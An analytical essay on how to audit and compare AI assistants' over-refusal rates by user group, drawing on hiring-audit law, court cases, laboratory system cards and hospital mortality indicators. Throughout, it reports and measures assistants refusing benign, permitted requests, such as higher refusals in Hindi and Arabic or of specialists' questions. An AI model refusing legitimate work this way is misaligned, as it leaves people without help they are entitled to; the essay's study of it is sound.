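Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false result. If two assistants are identical in 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Eloundou and colleagues used when searching for differences in style, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups, each test must pass a 0.25% threshold, and telling a 2% refusal rate from a 3% one takes about 7,300 requests per assistant instead of 3,800. An auditor can limit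 this increase by naming a few main groups in advance.

Finally, an auditor can withhold the rate for any group below a minimum size, such as 100 users. This protects individuals and removes the noisiest figures, but it also hides small groups such as virologists, who may get the most refusals. If only one group is missing, readers can work out its figures by subtracting the others from the total, so the auditor has to withhold a second group too. Merging small groups avoids these gaps, but the merged rate may describe none of them well.

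### When the grader makes more mistakes for one group

A larger sample doesn't correct a grader's bias. Suppose an assistant refuses 2% of requests in both English and Hindi, and the grader recognises 95% of refusals in each language. It also mistakes 1% of English answers for refusals, but 3% of Hindi answers. The measured rates are 2.9% for English and 4.8% for Hindi, so reporting by language would show a gap that doesn't exist.

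Comparing two assistants within Hindi is safer because the same errors affect both. In this example, the measured difference would be 92% of the true difference, and the ranking would be correct. This no longer holds if the grader grades one assistant's style of reply more accurately than the other's.

A model that grades replies can be less reliable for some groups than for others. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of harmful stereotypes with the average ratings given by paid crowd workers, using about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. When Llama 3.1 405B was the grader, the correlation for Hispanic and White names was 0.69, so the low figure was partly due to the choice of grader.

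Dialect can cause similar errors. Haq and Saldías cite research in which automated detectors of harmful content flagged African American English disproportionately often. If an auditor used such a detector to decide which requests were benign, the over-refusal rate could leave out harmless requests in that dialect, along with any refusals of them.

Refusals are easier to grade than harm, at least in English. Al Hasan and Biswas used two graders, which gave Llama-3.1-8B over-refusal rates of 8.61% and 8.71% on one benchmark, but harmful-output rates of 0.11% and 1.12%. In a human check of 50 replies, the human labels matched one grader's 47 times and the other's 41 times. The paper describes the 50 replies as cases where the graders disagreed, but they can't have disagreed on all of them, because the two counts add up to more than 50. All the prompts were in English, so the check doesn't measure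 errors in other languages.

An auditor can measure these errors by having fluent speakers regrade a random sample of replies in each language, then correct the rates:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarms) ÷ (share of refusals recognised − false alarms)

The false-alarm rate here is the share of answers that the grader mistakes for refusals. The correction recovers the true refusal rate of 2% in both languages, but only if the auditor knows the error rates precisely. With 200 regraded answers, a false-alarm rate of 3% has a margin of error of ±2.4 points, which is larger than the refusal rate. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 4,500 regraded answers in each language.

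## What do laws, standards and laboratories require or publish now?

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits to report results by group for software that employers use to screen job applicants. The law is much more specific than anything that applies to AI assistants, but an audit that reports results by group as it requires can still allow a reversal.

### New York City's hiring law

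Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The next step is to compare the groups:

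impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

The auditor must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. Among Black applicants the order reverses, with 45.7% of women and 42.0% of men selected, which an audit by sex alone would not show.

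An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, three of the 14 combined groups are that small: Native American men, Native American women, and women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. The summary must still justify the exclusion and give each excluded group's size and selection rate.

The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much these people could matter. If x applicants are unknown, and all of them might belong to one group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

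selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

The city's example has 250 applicants whose group is unknown, so the selection rate for its 1,181 women could be anywhere from 39% to 56%, and the rate for its 41 Native American applicants anywhere from 6% to 92%. These extremes assume that all 250 belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. Still, companies know the race or profession of few of their assistants' users, so an audit of refusals by those traits would have far more unknowns.

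The law covers a general assistant only when an employer uses it to score, rank or classify candidates and either gives the result more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. It has no rule specific to refusals. If an assistant refused to assess some applicants and nobody else moved them forward, the refusals would lower the selection rate for those applicants' group but would not appear as a separate figure.

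### How pooled data can reverse a result

The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. But employers hire for different jobs and set different pass marks, and the ratio of men to women among their applicants may differ.

Suppose two employers use the same tool. The first has a low pass mark and mostly female applicants, and the second has a high pass mark and mostly male applicants.

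| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 440 of 800 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.92 |
| Second employer | 30 of 200 (15%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both employers | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 1.68 |

Each employer selects women less often than men, but the pooled audit would give women an impact ratio of 1.00 and men 0.60. The second employer could post this audit on its website, although its own ratio for women is below 0.8, which American regulators have long treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The audit reports results by sex, as the law requires, but it would also have to report each employer separately to reveal the problem.

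Some auditors average results across employers instead of adding up the counts. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which Pfizer posted, covers HireVue's tests at several employers. DCI analysed each employer's use of a test separately because, in its view, the results could not be "collapsed across implementations". It then averaged the selection rates and took the geometric mean of the impact ratios. For the two invented employers, this method would avoid the pooled audit's mistake, giving average selection rates of 35% for women and 40% for men, and an impact ratio for women of √(0.917 × 0.75) = 0.83.

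The method can rank groups inconsistently when a group is missing from some employers' data. DCI included a group only where it made up at least 2% of the sample, with at least three applicants above the pass mark and three below. On a test of communication skills, Hispanic women had a slightly higher average selection rate than white women (0.70 against 0.69), but their impact ratio compared with white women was 0.93, which puts them clearly behind. The most likely explanation is that the two average rates cover different sets of employers, and that Hispanic women's average leaves out some of the stricter ones. DCI warns readers that they can't calculate the ratios from the average rates. Even so, the order of the two groups in this real audit depends on how the auditor combined the employers.

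Readers can seldom check such things. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They could not identify the job for 62% of the audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some of these the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator.

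An employer comparing two vendors' audits therefore faces the same problem as someone comparing two assistants' pooled refusal rates. The applicants, jobs and pass marks differ, and the rules include no method for adjusting for these differences.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

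This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department responsible has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to expect tougher enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires the city to study how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate city rule on AI chatbots was still a proposal in November 2026.

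### Connecticut v. Teal

American courts dealt with misleading overall figures long before AI assistants existed. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a written examination that employees of a state agency had to pass to become permanent supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed. This was about 68% of the pass rate for the 259 white candidates, which implies that roughly 80% of the white candidates passed.

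In the end, however, the state promoted 11 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 white candidates (13.5%), according to an article from the Cato Institute. Among those who passed the examination, it promoted about 42% of the Black candidates and 17% of the white ones. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" showed there had been no discrimination.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that civil rights law protects each individual from discriminatory barriers, so the state could not make up for an unfair examination by promoting more of the Black candidates who had passed it. According to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government reference service, most federal courts that had considered the bottom-line defence had accepted it, and federal guidelines from 1978 had included it. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that a claim about a test's effect on a group should depend on how the whole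 group fared in the end.

The two sets of figures in *Teal* describe successive steps, not separate groups of candidates, so the case isn't an example of Simpson's paradox. It is relevant to assistants because a request can also pass through several steps. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of benign requests from chemists and 2% from everyone else, and the model then refuses 1% of chemists' remaining requests and about 9% of everyone else's. Both groups have an overall refusal rate of about 11%, but the model's lower refusal rate for chemists doesn't help a chemist whose request the filter blocked. Employment law doesn't apply here, but the reasoning in *Teal* suggests that an auditor should report the filter's results separately.

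Courts have taken different views on pooling, depending on the facts. In *Paige v. California* (2002), a case about promotions in the state's highway patrol, a federal appeals court accepted that combined statistics can be better evidence than separate ones, for example when the separate samples are small. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court reasoned that a regional pay gap didn't prove a gap in every store, because a few stores could account for it. Local managers made most of Wal-Mart's pay decisions, much as individual departments decided on admissions at Berkeley.

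The federal guidelines on hiring tests may soon be withdrawn. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) of pushing employers towards race-based decisions. The commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would not remove New York City's requirement, because the city based its calculations on the guidelines but wrote the formula into its own rules. It also would not overturn *Teal*, which interprets the law itself.

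### European rules and voluntary standards

The European Union's AI Act requires group results mainly for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools but not general assistants as such. As adopted in 2024, it requires their providers to describe, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for the particular groups of people they are meant for. The Act lets providers decide which groups to report and has no formula like New York's.

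The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that assistants run on. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives more detail. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so refusing a nurse's question about a drug dose hardly matters under the code. Neither the Act nor the code requires companies to publish refusal rates by user group, and the 2026 amendment on sensitive data didn't change that.

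The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers only voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) suggests that developers may break down accuracy results by segment of the data. A companion document on generative AI (2024) recommends measuring performance, including quality of service, across demographic groups and subgroups. Refusing a benign request is poor service, so a company that followed this advice would have reason to measure over-refusal by group. But it would still have to choose the groups, prompts and weights itself.

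The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression, tasks whose answer is a category or a number. It fits a filter that sorts requests into "allow" and "block" better than it fits a language model that writes a partial refusal.

| Rule or standard | Assistants | Refusals | Results by group | Comparing systems with different users |
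|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Only as hiring tools | Only as failure to select | Required | No method |
| US employment law | Only as hiring tools | Only as part of a selection process | Common as evidence in court | Courts decide when to pool data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only in high-risk uses | Not mentioned specifically | Where appropriate | No method |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Through the underlying model | Mainly failures to refuse dangerous requests | Not required | No method |
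| NIST framework and companion document | Yes, voluntarily | As part of quality of service | Recommended | No method |

### What the laboratories publish

Companies publish more about refusals than these rules require. In February 2026, Anthropic published over-refusal rates for seven languages in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Language of the prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
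| English | 0.22% | 0.37% |
| French | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Russian | 0.46% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.79% | 0.56% |
| Korean | 0.92% | 0.82% |
| Arabic | 1.35% | 1.09% |
| Hindi | 1.49% | 1.06% |
| All seven | 0.83% | 0.68% |

Opus 4.6 refused benign requests less often than Opus 4.5 in six languages but more often in English. The overall figures match a simple average of the seven rates, so English makes up one-seventh of the overall figure. If more than about 57% of these requests were in English, and the rest were split evenly between the other six languages, Opus 4.5 would have the lower overall rate.

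Anthropic left out the margins of error for individual languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the overall margins imply a margin of about ±0.17 points for the 0.15-point gap in English, so the crossover could be due to chance. The overall rates alone do not show that there was a crossover.

The differences between languages within one model are larger. Opus 4.6 refused benign prompts in Arabic and Hindi almost three times as often as in English. It gave harmful replies to 0.89% of harmful prompts in English and 0.13% in Arabic. This suggests that the model was generally more cautious in Arabic, which the two rates pooled across languages would not have shown.

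The same card reports a much bigger crossover between types of prompt. Anthropic wrote a harder set of benign prompts in English, many with long explanations of why the user was asking. In one, a medical student describes an upcoming presentation in detail before asking about the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated such explanations as a sign of deception and refused, while Opus 4.6 answered.

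| English prompts | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benign set | 0.04% | 0.37% |
| Harder benign set | 8.50% | 0.04% |

In a mixture of these two kinds of benign request, Sonnet 4.5 would have the lower over-refusal rate only if the harder kind made up less than about 4%. This threshold is rough, partly because the harder set left out prompts about explosives. But doctors and researchers may well write longer explanations than other users, so even a small difference in the share of professional users could change which of the two models refuses less overall.

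Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 went back to a single figure for all seven languages in its main over-refusal table. In its October summaries of Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) reports several results separately for the API and claude.ai. Such figures can reflect very few refusals. For instance, Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of legitimate requests about elections, which is one request in a set of 300.

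According to the summaries, Opus 5.5's biology safeguards are broader than those of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and also restrict some legitimate research. A biologist choosing between the three would need to know how often each blocks benign biology requests with its safeguards on, which refusal rates for elections or political questions don't measure.

OpenAI reports figures for GPT-5.6 Sol by type of content, but each of its forecasts for ordinary use is a pooled rate. Because OpenAI applies different rules to teenagers and to some life scientists, a forecast for the average conversation may be far from the rate that a parent or a laboratory needs.

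Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) instead reported changes from an earlier Gemini model, with one line for safety across languages and another for unjustified refusals. Readers can tell from these figures whether Google's model has improved, but they can't compare them with Anthropic's percentage of refused prompts or OpenAI's rate per conversation turn.

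## Should a standard require results by user group before assistants are compared?

A new standard could settle what current rules leave to companies, and there are at least four defensible ways to write it. It could always require results by user group, or require them only when the assistants' user mixes differ or are unknown. It could instead require the same test prompts for every assistant. Or it could accept the pooled rate when the question is about total harm or total refusals.

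### The case for each answer

The argument for always requiring group results is that readers can calculate a pooled rate from group rates and the user mix, but can't recover group rates from a pooled rate. Al Hasan and Biswas take a similar view of groups mentioned in prompts, arguing that overall safety figures hide differences between them. Airavata, for example, gave harmful replies to 8.99% of harmful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate they found for any group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) goes further and calls aggregate scores "structurally incapable" of ensuring fairness. It proposes letting readers rank models by their own priorities, which requires evaluators to publish separate results.

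A less demanding standard could require results by group only when auditors can't show that the assistants have the same user mix. Matching mixes rule out a reversal, so the money saved on group reporting could go on a larger sample. Pfohl and colleagues don't propose this rule, but their work supports it. They recommend that evaluators who report by group also state their causal assumptions and, where necessary, reweight the results. Requiring the same table from everybody could encourage auditors to fill it in without taking these steps.

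Testing every assistant on the same prompts would remove the difference in users instead of reporting it. Outsiders could run and repeat the test without seeing private conversations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for evaluation reports, comes close to this position. Evaluators who use it state which datasets, prompts, scoring methods and access conditions make their comparison fair.

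The argument for the pooled rate is that some harms don't depend on who asked. If an assistant helps someone stalk a former partner, the victim is harmed just as much even if the assistant rarely gives such help to the stalker's user group. A government that wants fewer victims should count all harmful replies, and that count depends on how people actually use each assistant. Yu and colleagues take a similar view when they weight failure rates by how common each type of request is.

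### What the pooled rate gets right

In the example, assistant A actually refused 920 of its 10,000 requests and assistant B refused 410. If one refusal in ten leads to a complaint, A's maker should expect 92 complaints for every 10,000 requests. If it used A's standardised rate of 6.05% instead, it would expect only about 61 and hire too few people to answer complaints.

The pooled rate misleads when people treat it as a property of the assistant or use it to predict what a different set of users will experience, and rankings usually encourage both mistakes.

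### Four decisions

If a regulator ranks A and B by the pooled refusal rates in their logs, B comes first, although A refuses both general users and specialists less often. Publishing this ranking would also give A's provider a reason to turn specialists away. Without them, A's pooled rate would fall from 9.2% to 2% and A would overtake B, even though its remaining users would get no better service.

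The regulator therefore needs group results. A regulator rarely knows the companies' user mixes in advance, so the conditional rule would also require group results, as long as it treats unknown mixes as different. Testing the assistants with identical prompts would be a useful check, but it can't show how an assistant treats real accounts, where the user's age, verification status or earlier conversations may change the reply.

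A hospital choosing an assistant for its own staff can use published group rates to draw up a shortlist. If specialists send 80% of its requests, it should expect A to refuse 16.4% and B 20.6%. But its toxicologists may not resemble the specialists in the published data. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas et al., 2021) discusses the choice between data on past and future users, and the option of testing a system where people will use it. The hospital could assign staff at random to A or B for a month and compare the two groups on the share of each employee's requests that the assistant refused.

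The overall rates from such a trial would already reflect the hospital's own mix, so it could choose between the assistants without dividing the staff into groups. To tell 16.4% from 20.6%, it would need about 1,300 independent requests to each assistant. If every employee sent 20 requests with a correlation of 0.05, it would need about 130 employees per assistant. A small clinic couldn't manage this and would have to rely on published group rates.

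A laboratory comparing two versions of one model usually gives both the same prompts, so the conditional rule would exempt it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* suggests that this exemption would be a mistake. In that experiment, training against gender bias made all three models worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, although the questions were the same before and after training.

These were bias scores, not refusal rates, but an update that refuses fewer people overall could harm one group in the same way. The laboratory already knows the language and subject of each test prompt, so it could report by group with little extra work. But it may compare dozens of versions in a week, and nobody needs a public report on each. A standard could require reporting by group only when the laboratory publishes a comparison or uses it to approve a release.

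A public body that wants to know how much harm chatbots did last year should add up the harmful replies, because standardising the rates would replace the actual total with a hypothetical one. The body would still need to separate serious harm from minor harm. But Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

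The body may also have no logs. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from the people an AI system affects, and uses VAERS, the American system for reporting problems after vaccination, as a model. According to the paper, no public system like this is known to be in mainstream use for AI. Such reports can prompt an investigation, but they can't give a total, because many people never report. To predict what would happen if people moved from one assistant to another, the body would still need group rates.

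Based on these cases, a standard should require results by user group for rankings and release decisions, but not for every audit. Anyone who ranks assistants should publish these results or justify leaving them out.

### Objections

#### Cost

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits, for example, can be combined in 1,024 ways. No auditor could cover every subgroup, so a standard could require results for only a few.

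For those groups, the cost depends mainly on grading. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a deployed system's logs already contain the conversations, so an evaluator pays only to review and grade them. Its method also gives more precise estimates from small samples, much as a multilevel model does.

Suppose an auditor grades 5,000 replies from each of two assistants to each of six user groups, or 60,000 replies in total. At one cent per automatic grade, this would cost $600. Checking the grader by having people regrade 4,500 answers in each of seven languages would cost $31,500 at a dollar per answer. These prices are assumptions, but they suggest that a large company could easily afford the work, while a university group might need help with the human checks.

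The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* describes interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who had trouble even choosing performance measures. A standard that specified the measures and the main groups would save each team from choosing them alone.

#### Privacy

Grouping users by language, country or access tier only partly addresses concerns about unfair refusals, because those concerns are often about race, religion or disability. Barocas and colleagues treat consent as a consideration in designing an evaluation, and some users may reasonably not want a chatbot company to record their religion, even for a fairness audit. For these traits, experiments that vary the user's stated identity may be the best evidence a standard can demand.

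#### Chance findings

Random variation can decide which group an audit identifies as worst served. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited models that made predictions from American census data. He compared runs with complete data that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the records sampled. The worst-served combination of race and sex was different 58% of the time.

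Publishing margins of error and repeating the audit would reveal this problem. The problem doesn't justify withholding group results, because some differences are larger than chance would produce. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings fitted to a particular language and task separated models more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes or to votes from particular hours.

#### Selective choice of groups

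A company can follow a rule to report by group and still mislead. Suppose that specialists send 40% of A's requests and 5% of B's in every age band, so that A refuses 9.2% of requests at every age and B refuses 4.1%. B's maker could publish refusal rates for five age groups, show the lower rate in each, and claim that user mix can't explain its advantage, although B refuses both specialists and general users more often than A does.

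This is the most serious objection to requiring only "results by user group". The standard has to specify groups that could plausibly affect both which assistant people choose and how often they are refused. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a particular suspicion, from exploratory ones, which search for unexpected problems. An auditor can do both, but should name the confirmatory groups in advance and label the others as exploratory.

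#### False reassurance

Equal refusal rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose an assistant serves teachers and other users. Half of the other users' benign requests concern sensitive subjects, and the assistant refuses 9% of those and 1% of the rest. Only a tenth of teachers' benign requests are sensitive, but the assistant refuses 14% of those and 4% of the rest. Both groups have an overall refusal rate of 5%, although the assistant refuses teachers more often on both kinds of request. Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness.

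A company might also equalise the rates by making the service worse. Tomar tested a method that equalises error rates between groups and found that accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the worst-served group. A standard should therefore require auditors to publish group rates without requiring companies to equalise them.

### Lessons from hospitals

Health statisticians publish both crude and age-standardised death rates. A town needs the crude rate to plan its cemeteries, but a researcher asking whether the town is an unhealthy place to live needs the standardised one.

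Barocas and colleagues mention another precedent, the practice of reporting drug trial results by group to the US Food and Drug Administration. Trials assign patients at random, so both arms should have similar mixes. The group results are still useful because they can show that a drug works less well for some patients. Similarly, a laboratory can find that an update harms one group of users.

Hospital comparisons resemble comparisons of assistants more closely, because hospitals can influence which patients they treat and how they record them. The English *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) divides deaths at each hospital trust by the number expected for its patients. In the year to March 2026, 11 of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected, 8 had fewer and 99 were within the expected range. The publication describes a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that calls for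 investigation, not as a measure of the quality of care.

In an earlier edition, *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015), HSCIC warned that it was "inappropriate" to rank trusts by this figure. The indicator is indirectly standardised, so each trust's result depends partly on its own mix of patients. But demand for rankings is strong, and in 2025 England launched league tables of trusts that cover other aspects of performance, such as waiting times. According to HTN's *Top performing trusts listed in newly launched NHS Oversight Framework league tables* (2025), NHS England advised readers to allow for the type of trust, the dates of the data and the confidence intervals. A standard for assistants should assume that people will rank them despite any warnings.

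#### A duty to group before comparing

American law already requires one comparison of this kind. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays hospitals less if too many of their patients are readmitted soon after leaving. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* explains that, since fiscal year 2019, the agency has had to compare each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the scheme for people with low incomes.

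*Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty Status* compared the old and new methods for 3,173 hospitals. The number of penalised hospitals fell from 2,509 to 2,381 under the new method, and the reduction was largest among those with the most patients of low socioeconomic status. *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* cites a finding that, among the fifth of hospitals with the most patients insured by both Medicare and Medicaid, 14% no longer received a penalty.

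This rule groups hospitals rather than patients. If most hospitals that serve poor patients give them worse care, comparing those hospitals only with each other could make the worse care look normal. Reporting results for poor patients at every hospital would avoid that. For the same reason, a standard for assistants should compare A's refusal rate for specialists with B's, instead of comparing A only with other products that have many specialist users.

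#### Did hospitals game the adjustment?

There is good evidence that public reporting made some surgeons less willing to treat high-risk patients. New York began requiring public reports on heart surgery in 1989. According to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass operations fell from 4.17% to 2.45% by 1992. But in a survey, 66% of the state's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to do a bypass on a high-risk patient than an equally risky operation whose results were not published. If surgeons turned away patients who were sicker than the risk adjustment could detect, some of the apparent improvement came from treating healthier patients.

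One remedy was to leave the most extreme cases out of the published figures. Leivaditis and colleagues report that excluding heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, was associated with less avoidance of risky patients.

The evidence that hospitals manipulated their records is more mixed. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* cites a sharp rise in the share of British deaths recorded under palliative care between 2006 and 2013, and treats it as abuse of the data. If an indicator counts palliative patients as more likely to die, recording more patients as palliative makes a hospital look better. The SHMI doesn't adjust for palliative care because trusts record it so differently. The *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) give the percentages separately.

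Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness*, studied 48 million American hospital stays. In January 2011, Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list from 9 to 24, and patients immediately looked about 18% sicker, as measured by the number of conditions recorded. The increase was nearly the same for illnesses that could lead to a readmission penalty (17.7%) as for others (17.9%), so penalties probably didn't cause it. The longer lists also made readmissions slightly easier to predict, so at least some of the extra diagnoses were informative.

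Another result from the same study looks more suspicious. After hospitals qualified for payments for using electronic records, they recorded 0.195 more conditions per stay for the illnesses subject to penalties and slightly fewer for other illnesses. Gaming could produce this, but so could an effort to keep better records for the patients who most affected the hospitals' budgets.

Companies could use both tactics on refusal rates. In the earlier breakdown of specialists, A refused 65% of virologists' requests and 15% of other specialists'. Turning virologists away would cut its specialist rate from 20% to 15%. If A instead relabelled as specialists some general users who had sent 1,000 requests, 20 of which it refused, its specialist rate would fall to 820 refusals in 5,000 requests, or 16.4%, while its general rate stayed at 2%. Nobody would get fewer refusals, but A's standardised rate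 would fall from 6.05% to 5.24%. A standard therefore needs fixed definitions of groups and a record of whom each assistant excludes.

### A draft clause

The following clause is a synthesis that none of the works discussed here proposes as a whole. It would apply to anyone who publishes a ranking of assistants by refusal rate or harmful-output rate, or who uses such a comparison to approve a release.

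1. **Groups.** Before seeing any results, the auditor names up to eight user groups and explains why each could affect both the choice of assistant and the outcome. The definitions are the same for every assistant and use facts that the assistants cannot change. The auditor labels any group added later as exploratory. In a test with fixed prompts, the auditor may group the prompts by language or subject instead.
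2. **Counts and uncertainty.** For each group and assistant, the auditor publishes the number of users or prompts, the number of requests, the number of refusals or harmful replies, the margin of error and the grader's error rates. Users whose group is unknown have their own row.
3. **User mix.** The auditor publishes each group's share of each assistant's requests, or states that it is unknown, and lists any group that an assistant turns away.
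4. **Reference population.** The auditor chooses a reference population before seeing any results, gives reasons for the choice and publishes standardised rates. Pooled rates appear beside them, labelled as describing each assistant's own users.
5. **Crossovers.** The auditor tests whether different assistants lead in different groups. If they do, or if the data can't rule it out, the auditor may name an overall winner only for a stated range of user mixes.
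6. **Exemption.** The auditor may omit group results if the question concerns only past totals, or if the law or a small sample prevents reporting. The auditor publishes the reason and, for a missing group, how far its results could change the ranking.

Parts of this draft resemble Tomar's proposal for fairness audits, which requires nine disclosures. He would have auditors publish a baseline for interpreting each rate, such as how much it changes when they repeat the audit. Adding this requirement to the second part of the draft would help readers recognise chance findings, but auditors would have to run every audit at least twice.

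People who want group results in every audit would object most to the exemption, because a company could call a comparison a "past total" in its report but advertise it as a ranking. They would want the exemption to lapse as soon as anyone used the figures as a ranking. They might also reject the limit of eight groups, because it could leave out small minorities. Removing the limit would bring back chance findings, so it is probably better to keep it and allow any number of exploratory groups as well.

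Supporters of the conditional rule would object that the clause applies even when the user mixes are known to be equal. They would accept comparing the mixes first but require nothing further if they matched. Their approach would prevent reversals but miss crossovers and updates that harm one group.

People who prefer testing assistants on identical prompts would drop the user mix from the standard, and probably the reference population too. They could argue that outsiders can't check a company's figures for either, whereas anyone can rerun a prompt set. But a prompt set also gives weight to different kinds of request, and whoever writes it would still have to say whose requests it represents.

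Defenders of the pooled rate could accept the exemption for past totals. But they would oppose putting standardised rates first in a report on harm, because a harmful reply harms the same person whichever reference population the auditor chooses.

Companies would probably object most to publishing their user mix, because it would show competitors who their customers are. An independent auditor could keep the mix confidential and publish only the group rates and standardised rates. Readers could still apply their own weights to the group rates, but they couldn't check how much of the gap between two pooled rates came from differences in user mix.
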